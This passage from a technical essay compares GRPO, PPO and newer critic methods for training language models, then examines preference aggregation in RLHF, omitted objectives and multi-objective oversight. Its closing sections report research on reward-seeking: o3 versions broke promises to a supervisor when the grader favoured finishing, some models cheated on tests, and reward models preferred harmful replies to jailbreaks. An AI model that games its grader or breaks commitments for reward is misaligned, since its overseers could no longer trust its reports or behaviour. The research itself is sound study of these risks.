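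Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are right. The average reward is 0.25, so without the division every token in a right attempt gets +0.75 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25. An attempt that goes well until an arithmetic slip in the last line gets −0.25 on every token, including the correct ones. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

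The group average is also a rough estimate. For a question the model gets right half the time, Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that the typical error is about 0.19 with eight attempts and 0.13 with sixteen. Doubling the group size halves the number of different questions in a fixed-size batch. Training also has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group.

### Why many developers dropped the critic

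*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the reasoning model that did much to popularise GRPO, gives two practical reasons for choosing it over PPO. PPO's critic is usually about as large as the model being trained, which adds a lot of memory and computation. PPO also needed tuning because it was very sensitive to λ, the GAE setting that balances the critic's estimates against the actual result. At the common default of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. With λ = 1 it came close, but DeepSeek still considered GRPO more practical.

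The length of the answers probably explains this sensitivity. At λ = 0.95, the final result has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, in the advantage of a token 100 places before the end. The rest comes from the critic's estimates. If replacing those estimates with the actual result helps as much as DeepSeek found, the estimates were probably poor.

*VinePPO* (2024) had already found this by testing PPO's critic, which often misjudged unfinished solutions and ranked candidate next steps barely better than chance. *VinePPO* instead restarts the model from points within its answer and counts how often it goes on to succeed. On several maths tasks, this outperformed both PPO and methods that don't assign credit to individual steps, so step-by-step credit can help when the estimates are good. However, the extra attempts take a lot of compute.

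Near-chance ranking does limited damage, because most reasoning steps barely affect the chance of success. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an ordinary PPO critic on an agent that does household tasks in a text-based simulation. They compared pairs of actions available at the same moment by continuing the task three times from each. The critic correctly ranked only 57% of the 195 pairs with different success rates, but it correctly ranked 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action led to success all three times and the other to failure all three times.

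Some developers never dropped the critic. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists many projects that used GRPO. It also lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, with 32 billion parameters, and the much smaller TinyZero, which both used PPO.

### Fewer attempts, less computation or a higher score

Claims that critics make training more efficient can mean that a method needs fewer attempts to reach a given score, needs less computation in total, or reaches a higher final score. A critic that halves the number of attempts but triples the computation per attempt increases total computation by half. That could still be worthwhile for an agent that has to wait for a slow website or a laboratory instrument, but not for a model that only has to write text.

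### Repairing the standard critic

*Reinforced MLLM* (2025) describes two faults in PPO's critic and VC-PPO, an early attempt to fix them. Developers usually initialize the critic from a reward model, which gives biased estimates at first. With λ below 1, the reward also fades before it reaches the early tokens, so the critic learns little about them. VC-PPO trains the critic before the policy starts to change, and uses one λ for training the critic and another for computing the policy's advantages.

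*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also adjusted λ to the length of each answer, one of seven changes it made to PPO. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored higher on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, than models trained with GRPO or DAPO, which don't use a critic. But some of the changes concerned exploration, so the better critic may not explain the whole difference.

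In *TPPO*, Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary critic performed at chance level, and they changed how the critic calculates values. Their method uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the translator's rejected sample, the chance of success went from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.2, so the odds went from 1 to 1.5 to 0.25. Looking up the legal term multiplied the odds by 1.5, and misreading the idiom multiplied them by one-sixth. By Bayes' rule, each multiplier is the step's probability in successful attempts divided by its probability in failed ones. The translator looks up the term in 60% of successful attempts and 40% of failed ones, which gives 1.5.

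Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. An ordinary critic predicts the value at each token separately, while TPPO's critic predicts the change in log-odds at each token and adds up the changes so far. An error in any later value so helps correct the change predicted at an earlier token. The critic learns from the same right-or-wrong results as before and needs no extra attempts.

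The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with eight attempts per question, and averaged accuracy over seven maths tests:

| Method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 18.0% | 23.1% |
| VAPO | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| PPO | 34.6% | 37.5% |
| GRPO | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| TPPO | 41.6% | 45.9% |

GRPO beat both PPO and VAPO here, so VAPO's success with the larger model did not carry over. TPPO led by a wide margin. The larger model still reached 44.9% with only one attempt per question, where GRPO has no group to compare. TPPO's lead over GRPO was much smaller on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 19.9% to 19.0%. On scientific coding with a 9-billion-parameter model, TPPO averaged 7 points more than PPO, but this comparison did not include GRPO.

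It is not clear why TPPO works so well. When the researchers trained its critic and an ordinary critic on the same fixed policy with the same loss, TPPO's critic was right 52.7% of the time about whether the chance of success had risen or fallen, compared with 50.7% for the ordinary critic. That two-point difference seems unlikely to explain a gain of more than eight points. TPPO's estimates were also closer to the true chance of success at each point, and its updates were steadier. These differences may matter more, because at λ = 1 the advantage is the result minus the critic's estimate.

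### Critics that reason before they answer

An ordinary critic computes its estimate in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that this is often too little computation. Complexity theorists have constructed problems whose value functions take many sequential steps to calculate. If a widely believed conjecture is true, a network with a fixed number of layers cannot represent these functions unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

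Those problems are artificial, but the researchers found a similar pattern in maths. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed model would succeed from various points in its solutions. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied a lot between random seeds.

In GenAC, the critic first writes a short analysis of the unfinished solution, about 300 tokens on average, and then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. These reasoning critics made smaller errors than ordinary critics at every size, and larger ones did better. When choosing the best of eight continuations, the reasoning critic was right 33.2% of the time and the ordinary critic 20.4%, while random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

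A critic also has to estimate the chance of success for the particular model being trained. Shan and colleagues give the critic that model's size and recent success rate. Even with this information, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129 as a critic, while a trained critic with 8 billion parameters reached 0.051. GPT-5 is far better at maths, but the value function measures the chance that the smaller model being trained will succeed, and that model may fail at a step that is easy for GPT-5.

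The gain in final scores was modest. After 200 training steps on a model with 8 billion parameters, GenAC averaged 51.9% on six maths tests. GRPO averaged 50.0% over three runs and VC-PPO 50.9%. Shan and colleagues report only one GenAC run, which beat the best VC-PPO run by just 0.7 points, though they describe GenAC as clearly ahead. GenAC and VC-PPO, which both use critics, learned faster than GRPO at first, but VC-PPO then lost most of its lead.

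### Giving the critic information that the policy lacks

Venkatraman and colleagues gave their critic the completed sudoku grid. This is *privileged information*, which the critic receives during training but the policy never does. For tasks without a reference solution, the critic can instead receive other attempts at the same question and their results.

Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, found that seeing other attempts at the same problem helps the critic more than seeing the correct answer. The answer shows what success looks like, but other attempts also show how this model tends to continue and where it goes wrong. With 31 other attempts to compare, the critic's error in the middle third of a solution fell from 0.29 to 0.12. More attempts kept improving the estimates, but doubling the number reduced the prediction loss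 by only about a tenth.

It may seem that the extra information would distort what the policy learns. To see why it doesn't, suppose a model is equally likely to read an idiom correctly, which earns 1, or wrongly, which earns 0. Training follows the *policy gradient*, which raises or lowers the probability of each choice in proportion to its advantage. If the critic's estimate before the choice is b, the update moves the model towards the correct reading by 0.5(1 − b) after a correct reading and by 0.5b after a wrong one:

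| Critic's estimate | After a correct reading | After a wrong reading | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The average update is the same for any estimate, so a poor estimate adds noise but no bias. In general, the estimate contributes

b × Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = b × ∇Σ π(a | s) = 0

to the average, because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1 and a constant has no gradient.

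This works only if the critic's extra information doesn't depend on the next token, given what the model has written so far. A reference solution and a separate attempt at the same question both meet this condition, but the result of the current attempt doesn't. Manvi and colleagues trained a critic that was given that result, and it reached zero training error, but its estimates were uncorrelated with those of their working critic.

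The proof also assumes λ = 1. When λ is lower, the update also uses the critic's estimate after the token. That estimate depends on the token, so an inaccurate critic can bias the policy.

Venkatraman and colleagues kept λ at 1 in their main experiments. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mixed reasoning puzzles, on predicting the inputs or outputs of programs, and on sudoku. An ordinary critic did better than the group average on the puzzles, slightly worse on the programs, and clearly worse on sudoku. A critic with privileged information did best on all three. It received correct answers for the puzzles and sudoku, and three other attempts for the programs.

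They also tested TETHER, a precaution that takes less compute. It mixes the group average with an ordinary critic's estimate and gives the critic more weight as its predictions improve. TETHER always beat the ordinary critic. It also beat the group average on the puzzles and on formal proofs, matched it on the programs and did worse on sudoku, perhaps because the critic's predictions were poor early in training.

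Manvi and colleagues went to the other extreme and set λ to 0, so that the policy learned almost entirely from the critic's estimates. Each method trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 1,024 new attempts at maths problems:

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 9.5% | 72.4% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 79.6% |
| PPO, λ = 0.99 | 17.3% | 78.9% |
| PPO with other attempts, λ = 0.99 | 16.6% | 79.8% |
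| PPO, λ = 0 | 11.5% | 71.5% |
| PPO with other attempts, λ = 0 | 29.3% | 84.7% |

The better critic made almost no difference at λ = 0.99 but a very large difference at λ = 0. With an ordinary critic, setting λ = 0 removed most of the benefit of training, much as DeepSeek's experience would suggest. DeepSeek's result therefore seems to apply to inaccurate critics rather than critics in general.

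This method needs more than 1,024 attempts in total, because the critic had first trained on 32 attempts at every problem in three collections. Just 32 of those problems required as many attempts as the whole later phase. The researchers also trained the critic once and kept it fixed while the policy changed. Their result shows how quickly a model can improve when a good critic already exists, but not whether the critic would stay accurate over a long training run.

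Values of λ just below 1 may also be worth exploring. On the reasoning puzzles, Venkatraman and colleagues got significantly better results with λ = 0.999888 than with λ = 1. At 0.999888, the final result still has about 40% of its full weight for a token 8,192 tokens earlier. DeepSeek compared only 0.95 and 1, so it could easily have missed a benefit from values between them.

### Learning from actions an agent did not take

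For an agent, a step is usually a whole action, such as opening a cupboard, so far fewer steps separate a choice from its result. In Gao and colleagues' tasks, an agent can take at most 40 actions. With PPO's default setting of λ = 0.95, the result still has a weight of about 13% after 40 steps, so the default is much less of a problem.

The WM-PPO method makes more use of the critic by combining it with a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe after an action. At each step, the policy proposes four actions and carries out the first. The world model predicts the result of each distinct proposal, and the critic estimates the chance of success from that predicted result. Training then favors the proposal with the highest estimate, even if the agent never tried it. The average of the four estimates serves as an extra training target for the critic.

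Both predictions can be wrong, so WM-PPO checks them by returning to earlier points in some attempts, trying a different action and comparing the final results. If actions with much higher estimates have usually turned out better, similarly large differences between estimates get more weight in training. In one task, the agent had to focus on a non-living thing and then put it in a box. Focusing on air is allowed, but air cannot go in the box. The critics estimated the chance of success at 0.03 to 0.34 for focusing on air and 0.54 to 0.80 for going to the hallway. When the researchers tried both choices, focusing on air failed 24 times out of 24 and going to the hallway succeeded 19 times.

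The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on household tasks (ALFWorld) and elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld), both in text. CAPO and SO-PPO are refinements of PPO, and GiGPO is a critic-free method for agents:

| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 59.5% | 35.2% |
| GiGPO | 78.1% | 38.4% |
| PPO | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| CAPO | 87.2% | 21.1% |
| SO-PPO | 86.5% | 46.5% |
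| WM-PPO | 87.5% | 52.9% |

WM-PPO's three runs passed 80% on ALFWorld after 69,000 to 97,000 real steps, while PPO with larger batches needed 129,000 to 141,000. This is the clearest evidence that a critic can reduce the experience an agent needs. However, both methods have a critic, so the comparison shows only the benefit of using it on predicted results as well as real ones.

Fast learning on ALFWorld's household tasks didn't require a world model. CAPO, which changes how PPO limits its updates, passed 80% after 63,000 steps. On ScienceWorld, however, CAPO broke down in all three settings the researchers tried, while WM-PPO kept the settings chosen for ALFWorld. WM-PPO's advantage is therefore most convincing on the harder tasks.

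### What the gains cost

The new methods differ in what they held equal when they compared themselves with older ones:

| Method | Attempts or real steps | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GenAC | Same number as GRPO | About 4.5 times GRPO's |
| Critic with privileged information (Venkatraman and colleagues) | Same number as the group average | 1.5 to 2 times as many GPUs |
| Critic with other attempts (Manvi and colleagues) | Same number of new attempts, plus many earlier ones | Extra training for the critic, which also reads very long inputs |
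| TPPO | Same number per question as GRPO | A second network, as in PPO |
| WM-PPO | 3% fewer than PPO on ALFWorld, 13% more on ScienceWorld | 2.7 to 3.8 times PPO's GPU-hours |

Shan and colleagues estimated these figures from the number of tokens each network processes. By the same method, PPO uses 1.8 times as much computation as GRPO, and *VinePPO*'s restarts use nearly 8 times as much. A GenAC step uses about 3.8 times as much computation as a GRPO step, not counting the critic's pretraining, so GenAC saves computation only if it reaches the same score in about a quarter of the steps. Judging fewer, longer segments of each answer would reduce the computation, but might also lose some of the benefit.

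The evidence that learned value functions raise final scores is therefore much better than the evidence that they reduce total computation. A fair test would let GRPO use the same computation for more attempts or more training. Venkatraman and colleagues doubt that larger groups would help GRPO much more than they would help a method with a critic, but they did not test this. A larger group gives a more accurate estimate of a question's difficulty, but it still doesn't show how the chance of success changes within an answer.

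GRPO is still a reasonable choice for a developer who mainly wants a reliable method that needs little compute. An ordinary critic often does no better, and sometimes does worse. The new critics look more useful when real attempts are slow, or when a developer already has reference solutions or many old attempts stored.

Most of these experiments used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer and tasks whose answers a computer can check. The largest model, VAPO's, had 32 billion. Venkatraman and colleagues expect critics to help more as tasks get longer, because a single result then gives even less information about each step. That is plausible, but longer tasks also make the critic's predictions harder.

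### One reward and several goals

In nearly all of these experiments, the reward depended only on whether the model solved the problem, and the critic estimated the chance that it would. Some of the projects in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* rewarded two things, such as correctness and proper format, or correctness and suitable length. GRPO still needs a single number for each attempt, so someone has to decide how much each of the two should count.

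A critic cannot improve the weights that the reward gives to conflicting values. At λ = 1, it leaves the average update unchanged, so it only reduces noise as the policy learns the existing trade-off.

These results could still matter for agents with a separate critic for each goal, because each critic would need to be accurate. TPPO's formula would apply directly only to goals that end in success or failure. To find out whether better critics help with conflicting goals, researchers would have to train a critic for each goal, change the goals' weights and measure how quickly the policy adapts.

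## What goes wrong when human values are trained in through one reward?

A computer can check the answer to a maths problem, but not whether a translation reads well or a reply is kind. For tasks like these, developers of language models usually ask people to compare pairs of responses and train a *reward model* to predict their choices. The reward model scores each response, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Developers call this procedure *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

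### From many comparisons to one score

The usual reward model gives a response a the score u(a) and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−[u(a) − u(b)])

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and if the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring option has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted choices match the real ones as closely as possible. The formula treats disagreement among raters as noise, as if they all had the same preferences and sometimes made mistakes.

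Suppose a publisher shows 100 readers three translations of a page: literal (A), lightly adapted (B) and free (C). Sixty readers rank them A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. If every reader votes on every pair, B gets 140 votes (40 against A and 100 against C), A gets 120 (60 against each of the others) and C gets 40 (all against A). B has the most votes, although 60% of the readers prefer A to B.

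A reward model trained on these comparisons also puts B first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that, with enough data and randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. The reason is that the best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. If C has a score of 0, the best fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55:

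| Comparison | Readers who agree | Reward model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is better than B | 60% | 42% |
| A is better than C | 60% | 78% |
| B is better than C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions for B still add up to 140 votes per 100 readers, but the model is wrong about which of A and B most readers prefer.

B may well be a good choice, since every reader ranks it first or second. But without C, the free translation, A would have won by 60 to 40, so the rewards for A and B depend on which other options are in the data. Readers can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If 21 of the 60 who prefer A falsely ranked B last, B would drop to 119 votes and A would win with 120. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who want to influence a chatbot have the same incentive to misreport.

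Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income Americans pay for college. Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and find the information a small nuisance, worth −1, while the other 20% value it at +20. Mentioning the grant is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 on average, but 80% of the comparisons go against it, so RLHF trains the chatbot not to mention it.

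Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. If people instead reported their utilities as numbers, ordinary regression would recover the average. But one student's 20 and another's −1 would have to be on the same scale, and whoever reported the most extreme feelings would have the most influence, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be quite dangerous.

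### Two objectives in one set of data

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's comparisons but is not available to the reward model. Examples include the readers' tastes, the students' incomes, and the question the raters had to answer. In a well-known Anthropic dataset of comparisons, half the labels record which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half record which was less harmful. A reward model trained on all the labels at once is not given the question each label answers.

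Siththaranjan and colleagues trained separate reward models on each half and another on the combined data. They then tested them on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The jailbreak rate is how often a reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often it agreed with people about which of two responses to a harmless prompt was more helpful:

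| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of a distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The harmlessness model judged helpfulness correctly only half the time, no better than chance. The combined model preferred the harmful response for a quarter of the jailbreaks, since complying is usually more helpful than refusing.

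For the last two rows, the reward model predicted a distribution of scores for each response instead of one score. The distribution was wide where the two kinds of label disagreed. Ranking responses by their average score made the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks than the ordinary model. Ranking them by their 1st-percentile score cut the jailbreak rate to roughly half the ordinary model's but lowered accuracy by two points.

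The final ranking still uses one number per response, so a single reward can do better than the standard method if it accounts for the disagreement. The test covered reward models, but not chatbots trained with them. Training a chatbot to optimise a score for thousands of steps may expose flaws in the score that a fixed set of prompts does not reveal.

If the developer knows which question each label answers, it is simpler to train a separate model for each question. The developer can then train a language model to maximise the helpfulness score while keeping average harm, as measured by a *cost model* trained on the harmlessness labels, below a limit. No fixed scalar reward can express a limit on an average in general. Like any such limit, this one allows a chatbot to be very harmful to a few people if it is harmless to everyone else.

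### Objectives that the reward leaves out

Separate scores for helpfulness and harm don't measure a third concern if nobody asked the raters about it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an agent optimises only some of the things a person cares about.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about the sum of four amounts: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and space are limited, so the squares of these amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer rewards the system only for revenue and engagement.

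Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, and the system moves resources evenly from the second pair to the first:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

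For a while the reward and the true total rise together, so early results would reassure the designer. By the end, the system has used up everything the reward omits, and the site is worse than it was at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens whichever attributes are rewarded, if two conditions hold. First, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad, which is typical when resources are limited and each extra unit of something adds less value than the last. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. If it can fall without limit, so can the person's utility.

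The theorem assumes that the agent keeps optimising for as long as it can and that the omitted attributes compete with the rewarded ones for resources. A translation program rewarded for accuracy may write dull prose, but the reward doesn't favour the dullest possible prose unless dullness helps accuracy.

The damage here comes from omitting attributes, not from using a single number. A vector reward with entries only for revenue and engagement would do the same damage, and a scalar that included all four attributes would avoid it.

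One remedy is to make the agent leave the omitted attributes as they are. Any gain in reward is then a real gain, but the agent has to avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down. Another remedy is to keep changing the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources used to produce that increase. At the start, the sensitivity is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so rewarding the first two is correct. Halfway through, all four sensitivities are 1/10, so the designer should stop the system or change the reward.

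They prove that the person keeps gaining if the reward always covers the most sensitive attributes, the agent wastes nothing, and the agent changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks. The person must also be able to judge the omitted attributes well enough to know when to step in, and the agent must not interfere with the corrections.

### The safety case for separate objectives

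Vamplew and colleagues also want people to be able to correct an agent's priorities, and they argue that separate objectives make this easier. They start from an example that Silver and colleagues use in *Reward is enough* to show how a simple reward could produce general intelligence. An agent earns 1 point for every round pebble it collects, and to get more pebbles it might learn to use vehicles, persuade people to help, invent technology and found a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare the example to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

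The comparison is fair, but the danger it shows comes from maximising a reward that omits nearly everything people value. Adding a second entry for sand to the reward wouldn't make the pebble collector safer. Vamplew and colleagues are more convincing about what happens after a designer has made a mistake. They think mistakes are inevitable because people disagree about ethics, their priorities change, and the engineers who build a system usually aren't ethicists and may not be responsible for how others use it.

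An agent that estimates how a plan affects each objective can explain its decisions more fully to its overseers. A driverless car with one reward can report only that braking had the highest value. With separate estimates, it can report that braking added a minute to the trip but reduced the expected harm to a pedestrian. It can also report what it would have done with other priorities. Separate estimates also help an agent detect unfamiliar trade-offs. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a parrot loose in an automated factory. If the system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, it can ask a person or shut down safely. If there is no time, it has to act and report the decision for later review.

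They propose a *review-and-adjust* cycle. The agent first learns a set of policies that covers all the trade-offs its users might want. It then selects the policy that best fits their current priorities and carries it out. Afterwards an overseer reviews the results and decides what to change:

| Problem found in the review | Change |
| --- | --- |
| The agent chose the wrong trade-off | Select another policy, with no retraining |
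| Its estimates for an objective were wrong or very uncertain | Train it further |
| The objectives leave out something important | Add an objective and rebuild the system |

The scheme helps most with the first problem, where a scalar agent would have to learn again under a new reward. It helps less when an objective is missing, because the agent has no estimates for it.

Learning policies for every trade-off could also take a lot of training. With ten objectives and weights in steps of a tenth, there are 92,378 sets of weights. Many would lead to the same policy. A single neural network could take the weights as an input, but it would still have to learn how behavior should change with the weights.

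Vamplew and colleagues accept that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or be too complex for them to understand, and that separate objectives don't guarantee control. They still expect a system with separate objectives to be more transparent than one with a single objective. That seems likely if the system's decisions really depend on its separate estimates for each objective.

### Combining the scores

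A system with separate scores still has to combine them before it acts. Adding them lets a large gain on one objective hide a serious loss on another, while looking only at the worst objective ignores all the others. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tried several formulas between these extremes. The most successful one transforms each score x and then adds the results:

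f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

The formula gives gains less weight as they grow and losses much more. A plan that scores 10 on one objective and −3 on another gets 2.4 − 19.1 = −16.7, so the agent prefers to do nothing, which scores 0. Of the translator's three Saturdays, the all-work and all-friends days each score 2.4, and the mixed day scores 3.2.

Smith and colleagues tested the formulas in four small grid worlds, each with one objective for finishing the task and another for avoiding side effects. In BreakableBottles, the agent delivers bottles and can carry two at a time, but carrying two brings a 10% chance per square of dropping one. A dropped bottle breaks and loses the agent 50 points. On this task the agent learned faster than with an earlier method that prioritises the safety objective until that objective reaches a set threshold. The researchers ran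 every condition 100 times, with 5,000 training episodes per run, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the advantage was on one simple task with two objectives, which is weak evidence of how the formula would balance ten human values.

The result of such a formula also depends on the units. If a plan scores +2 for work and −1 for safety, the formula converts these scores to 1.10 and −1.72. The total is −0.62, so the agent refuses the plan. If the designer measures safety in units twice as large, the same harm scores −0.5, which converts to −0.65. The total is then +0.45, so the agent accepts. Smith and colleagues include a scaling factor for each objective but leave it at 1, and suggest that a person could set it or the agent could learn it.

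Language-model training has a similar trap when GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for a short one, and the model produces one attempt of each kind:

| Attempt | Advantage from the summed reward | Sum of separately scaled advantages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and short | +1.1 | +2 |
| Correct and long | +0.9 | 0 |
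| Wrong and short | −0.9 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | −1.1 | −2 |

Scaling each reward separately stops a reward with large values from dominating the others. But here it also erases the developer's decision that correctness matters ten times as much as length, so a long correct answer scores no better than a short wrong one. The developer has to apply the weights after scaling.

In each case, someone has set the trade-off by choosing a weight, a limit, a unit or a set of raters. With separate objectives, that choice is easier to see and change, but someone still has to make it.

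A list of objectives could also preserve the values of whoever wrote it. A translation system trained on readers' tastes in 1950 would still produce translations suited to those readers, and adjusting the weights would not add objectives they had never thought about. Asking new readers might not be enough either, because people's tastes depend partly on what they read. If the system had translated most of their books, they would tend to rate its style highly. A review like the one Vamplew and colleagues propose can correct this only if the reviewers can add and remove objectives, and if some of their standards come from outside the system.

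### What a system learns from its reward

Even if the publisher solves all of these problems and finds a reward that ranks every outcome correctly, training on it could still produce a system with the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The agent learned to run to the right instead. The reward was correct, but running right had earned just as much reward during training.

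Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made the general argument in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In policy-gradient training, the reward determines how much each update strengthens or weakens the computations that led to an action. The policy doesn't have to represent the reward or pursue it. If the translator gets a bonus whenever she delivers on time, she may become punctual out of habit, come to care about her clients, or start to care about the bonus. In all three cases, she delivers on time while the publisher pays the bonus. If the bonus stops, or there is a way to collect it without delivering anything, what she does may depend on why she was punctual.

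A critic does represent reward, because it is trained to predict it. But after PPO training, developers normally use only the policy, so an accurate critic doesn't show what the policy aims at. Turner's argument is weaker for an agent like MuZero, which searches for actions with high predicted rewards and values each time it moves. It does pursue the reward it has learned to predict, although its predictions may be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

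Steven Byrnes, whose model of valence combines many drives in one signal, has suggested that designers could use value estimates to see what a system is trying to achieve. They would divide the reward into parts, such as accuracy and the user's approval, and train a value estimate for each. If a plan had a high estimate for approval and a low one for accuracy, the designers could intervene before the system carried it out. This should work best for a system that chooses plans using those estimates. For a policy that doesn't use them, the estimates would show which rewards a plan was likely to bring but not why the policy had chosen it.

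### Testing whether a model seeks reward

Turner's argument doesn't settle whether a model will come to pursue reward. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that aims to do what they intend, so the researchers changed what the model believed to tell the two apart.

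Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding task, which they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If a model ignores what its grader wants, the first copy should be no more likely than the second to break the promise.

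The documents had to mention both parties because models otherwise inferred one party's preferences from the other's. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law on coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and followed it. When the documents gave the parties conflicting preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three test models had learned to please on short programming tasks.

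The researchers then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often without documents as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. It could also be very honest, but mainly when it believed honesty would be rewarded. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against European law, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. So the training seems to have made the model more responsive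 to the grader in particular, not just to whatever it had recently read.

Training that rewards cheating seems to have a similar effect. The behavior of the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for versions that had already learned to cheat on tests to get more reward.

Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of coding task they tested. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. A model may also recognise this sort of test. One concluded that it should side with users because the graders would reward that, so a model that sides with users may still be seeking reward.

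vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. That counts against the idea that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks always produces reward-seeking. It doesn't refute the result for o3, because the two models differ in many ways, probably including how much reinforcement learning they received.

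### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Designers often try to prevent mistakes like the one with the coin by making training more varied. If the coin is sometimes on the left, always running right no longer works. But working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, so variety doesn't remove this strategy. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

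Suppose a developer has 10,000 training attempts to use. In a single environment, a model can practise a local trick, such as always checking for empty inputs, 10,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, it can practise each local trick only ten times, but it can still practise guessing what the grader checks in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis with a toy mathematical model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, even if it is very rare at first. The boundary between runs where reward-seeking dominates and runs where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

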